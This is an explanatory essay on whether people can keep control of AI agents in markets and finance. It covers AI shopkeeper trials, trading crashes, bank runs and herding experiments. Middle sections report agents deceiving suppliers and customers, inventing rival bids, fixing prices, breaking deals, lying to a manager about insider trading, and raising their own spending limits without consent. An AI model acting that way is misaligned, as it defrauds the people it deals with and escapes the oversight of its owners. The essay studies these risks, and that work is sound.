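The law is the strongest reason to expect people to keep control. Shareholders can replace a company's managers, whether human or AI, and a court can freeze the company's money. If an AI manager ignored the owners, the company would soon have trouble paying for what it needs to operate, such as electricity.

Critch's answer is that legal power is useless if using it would do people too much harm. A government could legally switch off the electricity grid, but it never would, because too many people depend on it. In one of his variants, governments find that they can't shut the automated companies down without a civil war against the companies and everyone who relies on them. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to spend their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. They add that a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less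 reason to listen to citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in this account runs in one direction, with each loss of influence leading to another until society reaches catastrophe without serious opposition. He thinks people would react long before that happened, because they respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Depositors who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money at once, and workers who believe AI will make them powerless might organise while they can still strike.

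One small sign of such a reaction came in June 2026, when Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the US markets regulator 13 questions about AI trading agents, although no such agent had caused a crash. The questions did not impose any rules. Jedlička also thinks major social conflict over AI is possible, and that some of the worst disruption may come from how people react to the expected arrival of advanced AI, as well as from the AI itself. His objection makes the slow, unopposed decline less likely without making a good outcome much more likely.

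### An AI shopkeeper and its manager

Defenders of delegation also reply that companies will choose obedient agents, because an agent that ignores instructions costs its owner money. Researchers have begun to test whether today's agents do what their owners ask, and they report three kinds of failure. An agent may be bad at the job, other people may talk it into working against its owner, or it may pursue a goal by means its owner never intended. Progress in AI should reduce the first kind, but an agent with the wrong goal becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable.

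Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of the language model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office in 2025. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Many of its failures were due to incompetence. For a time, it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sold for $15 online, it promised only to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also claimed for several hours to be a person in a blue blazer who would deliver orders by hand, and Anthropic doesn't know exactly why.

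The shop also lost money because the agent gave staff discounts when they asked for them and gave some items away. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers were getting the staff discount, the agent agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and extra shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss became rare. One of the most useful changes was a procedure that made the agent check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Anthropic also gave the shopkeeper an AI chief executive, which worked much less well. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds, doubled store credits and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The chief executive ran on the same underlying model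 as the shopkeeper and had many of the same weaknesses, which is a risk for anyone who plans to supervise AI agents with more AI agents.

The newer agents were still easy to manipulate. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to sign until somebody mentioned that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. When staff voted on a name for the AI chief executive, another employee claimed, without evidence, that everyone in one part of the company had voted for the same name. The shopkeeper agent believed this, confused naming the chief executive with electing one, and announced that a member of staff had won the job. Anthropic suspects that many of these problems come from training the models to be helpful, which makes them act like a friend rather than a merchant. Such mistakes cost little in an office shop. People still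 approved every purchase from suppliers, so the trial did not show what the agent would have done with full control of the money.

### False news and bad bargains

Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in 2025, simulates a market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. The best models chose well when suitable sellers were easy to find but did worse in more realistic searches. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a quick reply could be worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as better quality. If real agents shop like this, sellers will spend money on replying faster rather than on improving what they sell, much like trading firms that race to act on outdated quotes. Some models also sent payments to dishonest sellers.

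In financial markets, the false information could come from the news. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models. None of the papers described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model, and no design both traced a news item to its origin and checked it against other sources. In separate tests, three recent models sold everything they held in a company after reading one false headline. They did the same after reading the text of a hoax that had briefly cost a real company $2.2 billion in 2000.

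The models did no worse than human traders, who also fell for that hoax. The danger is greater when many such agents trade at once. When Wang and Saxena put 400 agents that decide like these models into a simulated market, one false headline caused a crash in every run. Even without false news, agents that sold when prices fell deepened a simulated crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. The damage disappeared when automatic halts and firm limits on losses operated outside the language model.

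These results depend on hundreds of agents making much the same decision, and real agents may not be that similar. The designs are also research projects rather than products. Only seven of the 15 had public code, and none of those seven could place a real order, so their lack of loss limits is less surprising. But builders copy published designs, and the brokerage Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for AI agents by September 2026. A customer who connects a copied design to such an account would have to add the missing limits or rely on the broker's.

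### Agents that pursue profit too well

In 2023, the research organisation Apollo Research ran an early test of whether an AI agent would break rules for profit. It had GPT-4, then a leading model, trade shares for an invented firm under pressure to improve results. The model received a tip about a secret merger and had been told that its manager disapproved of insider trading. It often traded on the tip anyway, then gave the manager a false reason for the trade.

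Models have changed greatly since then, but the problem remains. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which leading models, working as autonomous agents, sabotaged code or assisted fraud. These are case studies, so they don't measure how often such failures happen.

In Vending-Bench, the longest series of comparable tests on profit-seeking, an agent runs a simulated vending machine business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version lasts a simulated year, includes suppliers who try to cheat the agent, and averages the results of five runs. In a related contest, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines in the same place. The instructions tell the agent to do whatever it takes to end the year with as much money as possible.

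| Model | Tested in 2026 | Conduct that Andon Labs reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Told a customer that it had paid a refund when it hadn't, misled suppliers about past purchases, tried to fix prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | Fixed prices less often than earlier models, with no deception found, but performed worse |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Told a supplier about a cheaper offer that didn't exist, planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock |
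| Claude Opus 5 | July | Invented rival bids, broke 11 agreements with competitors, ignored complaints that called for refunds |

The middle two rows come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. The source for Opus 4.6 is *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. The sources for Opus 5 are TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and TechFeed, a Japanese news digest.

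Incompetence explains little of this misconduct, and nobody manipulated the agents into it. Opus 4.6 finished its year with about $8,018, against the previous record of $5,478. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the competitive version, which isn't directly comparable. According to TechFeed, Opus 5 went into wholesaling without being told to, and offered competitors bulk discounts if they let it set their retail prices. It also dropped an agreement with a rival model, Kimi K3, and didn't tell it for a week. Other companies' models misbehaved too. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

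It is debatable whether these agents disobeyed. Someone who says "whatever it takes" to a human shop manager doesn't expect fraud, and most managers would know that. But the same words also fairly describe how to play a competitive game, and a person who bluffs at poker isn't necessarily dishonest at work. Five days before Andon Labs published its results, Anthropic's own audit found that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models. Andon Labs' Petersson replies that nobody has established whether models can tell a test from real business as reliably as people can tell a video game from real life.

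Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) mentions seven real vending machines whose agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. It would help to test the same models with the same instructions in both simulated and real shops. If they cheated only in the simulated ones, the results in the table would be much less worrying.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but performed worse, which casts some doubt on the claim that companies will choose obedient agents. One pair of results doesn't prove that honesty costs money, since the models differed in other ways. But if honesty does cost money, a company could want an agent that obeys its owner and cheats everybody else. Competition would then reward an agent that invents a rival bid, at least until a supplier, a customer or a court found out.

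## Whether people can intervene at machine speed

Finding out that an AI agent has gone wrong helps only if somebody can still stop it. A person has to notice the problem, work out its cause, decide what to do and act, and each step takes time. Two trading failures, the flash crash of 2010 and the breakdown at the US broker Knight Capital in 2012, are documented in enough detail to time these steps. The programs involved were far simpler than today's AI, so the two cases show how much time people get to intervene rather than how a modern agent would behave.

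### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The main account of the crash comes from the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures. According to the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the main US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly.

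At 2:32 p.m., with investors nervous about the crisis in Greece, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to regulators quoted in Mother Jones (2010), the firm's program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". In an earlier sale of this size, the firm had used some manual trading and programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

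| Time | In the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls by another 1.7%, to its low of 1,056 points |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and soon rises |
| About 2:51 | The program finishes its sale |

Selling 9% of the volume keeps the seller a small part of the market, but it isn't always cautious, because volume can rise while liquidity disappears. High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, then started selling, because they rarely hold more than a few thousand between them. Soon they were mostly trading contracts with one another. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, but added only about 200 to their holdings, according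 to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Under the 9% rule, those 27,000 contracts alone would have triggered the sale of another 2,430, far more than the fast traders had absorbed.

By the time trading paused, buyers' standing orders had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The pause gave other buyers a chance to place orders. Waddell & Reed's program had sold only about 35,000 contracts by this point, and it sold the other 40,000 while the price was mostly recovering, so its selling did much less harm once buyers had returned. The pause probably helped bring them back, but the price had also fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters, and one crash isn't enough evidence to separate the two effects.

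Individual shares fared worse. Many firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, so at about 2:45 the programs stopped and people took over. They had to judge whether the prices on their screens were real and whether the exchanges would later cancel trades. Some left the market, while others traded by hand but could follow only a few shares because volume had risen almost tenfold.

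So few buyers were left that some sell orders matched one-cent bids, which market makers had posted only to meet a duty to quote some price. Shares in the consultancy Accenture briefly traded at one cent. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Most shares were back near their earlier prices by 3 p.m.

Each firm that stopped its program acted sensibly to protect itself, but together they removed the buyers that everyone needed. The pause in the futures market worked differently because it stopped sellers and buyers at the same time.

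### The dispute over what caused it

The regulators' staffs blamed the large sale in a nervous market with few buyers. CME, which runs the futures exchange, replied that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-mini trading, and that the sale was a legitimate way to reduce risk. The percentage is a weak defence of the program because the day's total includes the contracts that fast traders passed back and forth. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the industry also doubted the regulators' explanation.

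In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from home in London, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the 2010 flash crash. He pleaded guilty the following year. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but his plea doesn't establish that he caused the crash.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko et al., 2017) compared E-mini trading on 6 May with the three previous days and found that high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) takes this as evidence that automated systems can each work as designed and still destabilise a market together. If so, a supervisor watching one high-frequency trader's program that afternoon would have found nothing to correct.

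Nobody had any of these explanations while prices were falling. The regulators' staffs published their final report on 30 September, almost five months later, using far more data than any trader could see on the day.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's failure should have been easier to stop, because the fault was inside one firm, which could have disconnected the system. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems sent millions of unwanted orders over about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

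The system was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to another part of the software and didn't check whether Power Peg still worked.

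In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The developers gave the new code the signal that had once switched on Power Peg, an old function they intended to delete. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth switched on Power Peg, which no longer tracked whether an order was complete. If a customer wanted 100 shares, the server could buy 100 and keep buying. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had never meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

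Knight's staff had a chance to catch the fault before trading started. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The firm hadn't designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position growing in one of the firm's accounts, but they couldn't tell where it came from because the account collected leftover trades from several sources. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Staff reasonably guessed that the new code was at fault, since the trouble had begun on its first morning, and removed it from the seven servers that were working correctly. Removing it switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

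Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, so they tried to repair the router while it kept trading. They could have limited the damage by disconnecting it, even without understanding the fault. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $148 million a minute on average, and the final loss was about 7% of their total size. If the positions had grown evenly and lost the same percentage, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have cost about $50 million.

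An automatic limit could have stopped the orders even sooner. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected it to anything that could stop orders. At the average pace, the position would have passed that limit within the first second. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

### Price moves faster than a person can react

Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, looked for crises too short for people to play any part in. They searched US share trading from 2006 to early 2011 for moves in which a price changed at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 such moves, or about 14 per trading day. For comparison, they noted that even a chess grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds to realise that her king is in trouble.

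Price moves shorter than about a second were unusually common and followed a different statistical pattern from longer ones. Johnson and colleagues concluded that at these speeds markets enter an all-machine phase, in which crowds of programs using similar strategies compete. They also noted that these fast moves became more common around the 2008 financial crisis.

Johnson and colleagues' count is better supported than their explanation, because the data don't identify who traded. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, had already attributed many such moves to a kind of order, allowed by US rules, that lets a trader take one exchange's bids at lower and lower prices even if better bids remain elsewhere. In the small order book for an invented company, a sale of 500 shares used up bids at three prices. A larger sale that used up bids at ten prices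 could meet Johnson and colleagues' definition of a crash, even with only one seller. The link with 2008 is also weak evidence, because large price moves of every length are more common in a crisis.

On either explanation, nobody could have stepped in. But the harm from one of these moves is usually small if the price recovers. Someone who sells 100 shares at £9.92 instead of £10 loses £8. The moves would be much more worrying if they often grew into something like the flash crash, but Johnson and colleagues' count doesn't show that they do.

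### When a safety rule does the selling

Automatic safeguards can also make a fall worse, as they did in cryptocurrency markets on 10 October 2025. Crypto exchanges let traders borrow heavily. A trader with $100 might hold $1,000 of bitcoin, so a 10% fall would wipe out her money. To protect the lender, the exchange's software sells her bitcoin before the price falls that far. The sale pushes the price down a little more, which can trigger a forced sale of another trader's bitcoin.

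On October 10, 2025, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and crypto prices dropped sharply. The crypto data firm CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of forced closures of traders' positions within 24 hours, affecting about 1.6 million traders. Given an hour, some of them might have added money to keep their positions, but the exchanges had no common pause that could have given them that time.

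The software followed the instructions people had given it. Knight had a $2 million limit that would have blocked further orders, but did not use it. The crypto exchanges' limits triggered orders. Limits like these protect one lender but pass the problem on to the rest of the market.

### What people have time to do

| Event | How long it lasted | When people could notice | When they knew the cause | What stopped it |
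|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves counted by Johnson and colleagues | Under 1.5 seconds | Afterwards | Still disputed | Over before anyone could act |
| Main fall in E-mini futures | About 4½ minutes | While it was happening | Months later, and still disputed | An automatic pause |
| Knight Capital | 45 minutes | Up to 89 minutes before the market opened | Too late to limit the loss | Staff stopped the orders |

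Working out the cause takes by far the longest. In both the flash crash and the Knight case, people saw within minutes that something was wrong, but they couldn't explain it in time. Knight's fault was in ordinary code that its staff could read. A program that has learned its behaviour from data may be harder to diagnose, so a control that requires people to understand the fault first is likely to be too slow.

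People can't approve every trade at these speeds either. Knight's router made about 1,500 trades a second. At five seconds per approval, the firm would have needed about 7,400 people. At the end of June 2026, the Bank of England's Sarah Breeden judged it unrealistic to rely on a human in the loop for everything agents do, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026).

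People can feasibly approve fewer, larger decisions, but they may miss the fault. One person could have checked Knight's 212 customer orders in about 18 minutes, but would have approved them all because the orders themselves were fine. In the flash crash, the fund manager had chosen to make the sale, but the decision that mattered was to let the program sell at any price. A rule against selling at more than 1% below the price five minutes earlier would probably have paused the program before the worst of the fall.

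So the most useful thing people can do is set limits before trading starts, when they have time to think, though they still have to foresee what the limits should cover. Knight had a rule that capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 orders had. About ten months earlier, in October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because a system used test data in live trading. Despite that warning, Knight only made changes to prevent the same accident and did not review all its controls.

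AI agents may also be able to change their own limits. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale tested ten AI models on digital wallets from Circle, a company that issues a digital currency tied to the dollar. Nine of the models could raise their own spending limits without a person's consent, according to *Bankansturm in Minuten?* on the German crypto news site BTC-ECHO. The limit has to be somewhere the agent can't access, such as in the broker's or bank's software.

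People can also halt a system if the trouble lasts for minutes and they have permission to stop it before they know the cause. Halting Knight's system would have left some customers' orders unfilled, which is minor compared with losing $460 million, but the staff didn't know the size of the loss when they had to decide. A rule set beforehand would have helped, such as one telling staff to disconnect the router if it traded more shares than customers had ordered.

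People can repair some of the damage after the market calms. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades after the flash crash, but most of Knight's trades stood, and the firm survived only because investors put in $400 million within days. It merged with another trading firm the following year.

### Deposits that move in minutes

People can pause trading, and a pause of a few seconds does little harm. Stopping withdrawals from a bank is harder. A bank lends out most of its customers' money, so it can fail if too many of them withdraw at once. But if it refuses to pay, companies may be unable to pay wages, and customers of other banks may become frightened too.

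Bank runs had become faster before AI agents. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in the United States on 9 March 2023, and the bank expected them to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day. Mobile banking and social media sped up the withdrawals. Regulators had one night to prepare before they closed the bank on the morning of 10 March.

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in Milan on 16 November 2026 that AI agents could leave people much less time to intervene (*Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications*, 2026). An agent could notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble at a bank and move its owner's money at once. If many customers had similar agents, a run could unfold in minutes, faster than banks can manage their cash or regulators can step in, according to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron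 asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026). Barr was giving his personal view rather than the Federal Reserve's.

Suppose a bank has £10 billion of deposits and £2 billion in cash. If customers withdraw £100 million an hour, the cash lasts 20 hours, which gives the bank time to borrow from the central bank. If agents control £3 billion of the deposits and move all of it within ten minutes, the cash runs out in under seven minutes. The bank may own sound loans and bonds, but it can't turn them into cash that quickly unless it has arranged to do so beforehand.

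The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee raised the same concern ten days later. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the committee's view that autonomous systems could move deposits and investments faster and leave less time to respond, even if each system does what its owner intends. An agent-driven run would resemble the flash crash more than Knight's failure, because there would be no faulty server to disconnect. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) adds that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control single agents and groups of interacting agents.

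These warnings are forecasts. Neither Barr nor the committee is reported to have cited a run caused by AI agents, and the committee considers agents' use still limited in the most important financial functions. The evidence shows only that agents can attempt or make payments. Large banks have told Barr that agents have tried to act in customers' accounts without proof of consent, but he gave no figures. BTC-ECHO reports more than 138 million AI-triggered payments through one crypto payment system, mostly tiny sums for computing power or access to AI models.

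Such a run could be smaller than Barr fears. Deposit insurance covers up to £120,000 per person at each UK bank, so a well-informed agent would have little reason to move an ordinary customer's savings because of a rumour. Agents might also spread a rich customer's money across several banks in advance, which would leave less to withdraw in a panic. But agents could still move insured savings to a bank that pays more interest, and a bank could lose deposits quickly for that reason alone.

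Barr also wants banks to obtain explicit consent for each action an agent takes. This could be practical despite Breeden's doubts about a human in the loop, because most people move their savings only a few times a year and could easily approve each transfer on their phones. In a run, however, customers who wait to be asked may get their money out last, so they would have a reason to give their agents permission in advance. The speed of the run would then depend on how many of those agents reacted to the same news in the same way.

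## Whether AI agents trade alike

If one customer's agent sells at a bad moment, other people's agents may well be buying, so the orders partly cancel out. The orders stop cancelling out when the agents make similar decisions, and even a slight similarity makes a large difference.

### How similarity adds up

Suppose N traders place orders that vary equally in size and direction. The correlation between two traders, written r, measures how closely their orders move together. It is 0 if the orders are unrelated and 1 if the two always trade the same way. If every pair has the same correlation, then

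variance of total orders = N × (1 + (N − 1)r) × variance of one trader's orders

The variance is the square of the typical swing. For 100 traders who each typically buy or sell one unit, the formula gives these swings:

| Correlation between traders | Typical swing in total orders |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 units |
| 0.1 | 33 units |
| 0.5 | 71 units |
| 1 | 100 units |

When the traders are unrelated, market makers usually have to absorb only about 10 units. A correlation of 0.1 would be hard to notice between two traders, but it more than triples that amount. Having more traders doesn't solve the problem, because a large market dilutes individual mistakes much better than shared ones. If 10,000 traders are unrelated, their orders typically swing by 1% of what they would if everyone traded together. With a correlation of 0.1, the figure is 32%.

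AI could raise the correlation in several ways:

- Agents run on the same base model and share its mistakes.
- Different models have learned from much the same text or price history.
- Agents read the same news feed and react to the same false headline.
- Firms use the same risk rule, such as selling when prices become too volatile.
- Agents depend on the same supplier, so one outage stops them all.

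An outage can remove many buyers at once, as happened when firms switched off their programs in the flash crash. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, has named dependence on outside suppliers and correlated markets among the main risks of AI, according to Altiorem's *The financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*. The firms in the Bank of England's survey already rely heavily on three sellers of AI models.

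Having several suppliers helps less than one might expect. If 100 agents are split equally among four unrelated models, and agents on the same model always trade identically, the typical swing is still 50 units. With ten models it is 32. Real agents on the same model won't trade identically, because they have different owners and instructions, so how alike they are has to be measured.

### How a fall forces more selling

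Similar orders do more harm when traders have to sell even at prices they think are too low. Borrowing can force them to, as it did with crypto traders in October 2025. Suppose a fund owns £100m of shares, bought with £20m of its own money and £80m of loans, and its lender lets it hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If the shares fall by 5%, they are worth £95m and the fund's own money shrinks to £15m. It may now hold only £75m of shares, so it has to sell £20m worth.

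One such sale is hardly a problem. But if 50 funds hold the same shares under the same rule, they all have to sell at once, £1bn in total. If that lowers the price by another 4%, each fund's remaining £75m of shares drops to £72m and its own money to £12m. It then has to sell another £12m. The selling continues until the price is low enough to attract buyers who aren't bound by the rule.

These funds can get into trouble without AI. AI would add to the danger if it led them to choose the same shares beforehand, which could go unnoticed while prices were rising. The correlation between their orders might be low for years and then jump to nearly 1 within an hour.

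### A run on a simulated fund

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), published by the European Central Bank (ECB), summarises one of the most detailed tests of whether AI agents rush to exit investments at the same time. The researchers' working paper, *Ex Machina*, describes the experiment in full. The views are their own, not the ECB's.

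Fifty investors each own one share in a fund. Twenty always stay, and the other 30 are AI agents that decide at the same time whether to redeem, meaning take their money out now, or stay. An agent that redeems gets 1. To pay it, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, because it can't sell quickly at full value. Every redemption therefore leaves less for those who stay. If W agents redeem, each investor who stays gets

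2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

where θ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures the strength of the economy.

| Other agents who redeem | Reward for staying, θ = 0.45 | Reward for staying, θ = 0.6 | Reward for staying, θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 29 | 0.59 | 0.79 | 1.05 |

When θ is 0.45, an agent does better to redeem whatever the others do, and when θ is 0.8, it does better to stay. At 0.6, it should stay if fewer than 20 others redeem, and redeem if more than 20 do. Everyone staying and everyone redeeming are then both stable outcomes, as they are whenever θ is between 0.5 and about 0.77.

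The researchers first filled all 30 places with Q-learning agents, which use a simple form of reinforcement learning. For each level of θ, each agent keeps one score for redeeming and one for staying. After each round, it moves the score for the action it took a tenth of the way towards the reward. It usually takes the action with the higher score but sometimes picks at random, less often as training goes on. Each agent trained for 500,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated the whole process 25 times.

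These agents coordinated very well. They all redeemed when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. An investor would follow the same rule if she expected each of the others to be as likely to redeem as to stay.

The researchers then added the risk of default. The fund's investments now returned 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, instead of a certain 2θ. The average return was the same, so an investor who cares only about the average should have behaved as before. But the agents now redeemed when θ was below roughly 0.85, even though staying is better on average once θ is above 0.77, even if all the other agents leave.

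Their past losses explain why. Take an agent at θ = 0.8 that has correctly learned that staying earns 1.6 on average when everyone stays. One default lowers its score for staying to 1.44, and five in a row lower it to 0.94, below the guaranteed 1 from redeeming. Any given five rounds have only about a one in 3,000 chance of all ending in default, but training is long enough that such a streak is almost certain to happen. A single good round would lift the score back above 1, but late in training the agent hardly ever tries staying again. Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which got burned once and then avoided cold stoves too. The effect can also spread, because each agent that redeems reduces what the others earn by staying.

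When a default paid back 0.75 instead of nothing, with the average return unchanged, the point at which the agents stopped redeeming dropped by about 0.2. Slower learning delayed the run but didn't remove its cause.

### What the language models did in the same fund

The LLM agents were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning. All received the same instructions, with randomness set to zero. They all redeemed when the economy was weak and stayed when it was strong. The risk of default hardly affected their decisions, because they calculated the average return instead of learning from losses.

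When θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, the copies disagreed. Some stayed because they expected the others to see that staying together paid best. Others redeemed because they assumed the worst or treated the rest as equally likely to redeem or stay. Tiny numerical differences between runs of the same model apparently led the copies to reason differently.

Anand and colleagues describe this as a coordination failure that makes redemptions hard to predict, but a split is much milder for the fund than a run. If 15 agents leave when θ is 0.6, those that stay still get 1.07, compared with 0.79 for an agent that stays when all the others leave.

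The researchers also tried giving each LLM agent its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. The copies all reasoned the same way and redeemed if their estimate fell below a certain level, but because their estimates differed, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed in one trial. Agents can evidently share a model and a method and still act differently if their information differs. Private estimates also stopped the Q-learning agents from all moving together when there was no default risk, although more of them redeemed than theory predicts.

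The 0.85 is not a forecast for real funds, because the Q-learning agents were very simple and learned only from one another, and the LLM agents were copies of a single model that made each decision once. The researchers leave markets that mix the two kinds of agent for later work. But the hot stove effect could appear in any program that learns from results and stops experimenting. The researchers recommend safeguards that don't depend on which kind of AI traders use, such as circuit breakers, and the Bank of England's Breeden has proposed market-wide halts.

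### Whether language models follow the crowd

Agents can also trade alike by copying one another. Suppose analysts recommend a share one after another, each with a private hint that is right 70% of the time. If the first two recommend buying, the chance that the share is good is about 84%. A third analyst with a bad hint should still put the chance at 70%, so she also recommends buying. Everyone after her will do the same, and their private hints never become known. Economists call this an information cascade.

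Wang (2026), in *AI in Information Cascades*, points out that analysts are more likely to make a run of identical recommendations when they rely on the same AI signal. If the first two analysts had used the same tool, their agreement would count as only one hint, and the chance that they were right would be 70% rather than 84%. An analyst who knew they had shared a tool could correct for this.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether LLMs copy others less than people do. They gave four LLMs, two of them versions of Claude, the same task as a 2009 experiment in which 32 finance professionals in London traded an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each trader could see the earlier trades and had a hint that was right 70% of the time.

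In one version the price adjusted fully after each trade, so copying the crowd was never profitable, but in the other it adjusted slowly enough that copying sometimes was.

| Behaviour | Price | Professionals | LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their own hint | Adjusts fully | 46% | 61% |
| Followed their own hint | Adjusts slowly | 51% | 97% |
| Made the same trade whatever the hint | Adjusts fully | 19% | 9% |
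| Made the same trade whatever the hint | Adjusts slowly | 12% | 0% |

When the LLMs ignored their hints and traded, they always traded against the crowd. Hansen and Lee conclude that AI-powered trading could lead to fewer price bubbles.

Some of this independence was a mistake, however. In one round, the price dropped to 15.52 after a run of sales, and agents bought even when their own hint was bad. One explained that a bad hint left a 30% chance that the asset would be worth 100, so its value was 30. But the low price already reflected other traders' bad hints. Combining that price with one more bad hint gives a value of about 7, so the agent should have sold.

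The LLMs copied much more when Hansen and Lee told them when copying would be profitable. With this guidance and slow prices, they followed the crowd in 47% of decisions, and their average expected earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. They still missed many chances to profit from copying. Profit-seeking firms have a clear reason to give their agents similar guidance, so the low rate of copying seen without it may not carry over to real trading.

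When the colours of the hints were changed so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet coped well. If every trader had used the older model, they would all have made the same mistake without copying anyone. Hansen and Lee leave the effects of many firms using the same model to other research.

LLMs can also follow a majority very readily when they have no private information to weigh against it. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment in which each agent started with one of two random letters as its "opinion", then saw everyone else's and chose again. Groups running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, both older models, eventually agreed completely, although nobody had told them to conform.

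### Markets made of language models

Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market with an order book and gave LLM agents different roles. Some were value investors, who buy shares that look cheap, and others were momentum traders, who buy shares that are rising. In one example, a speculator agent used an expected dividend of $1.40 and an interest rate of 5% to value the share at $1.40 ÷ 0.05 = $28, and offered to sell at $29.50 when the price was $29.

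The agents followed their instructions even when this lost them money. Prices sometimes moved towards what the shares were worth and sometimes formed bubbles, depending on the mix of roles. How agents trade therefore depends on their instructions as well as their model. If a brokerage gave all its customers' agents the same momentum instructions, the agents could trade alike even if they ran on different models. Lopez-Lira also raises the possibility that agents built on similar models would react alike and make markets less stable.

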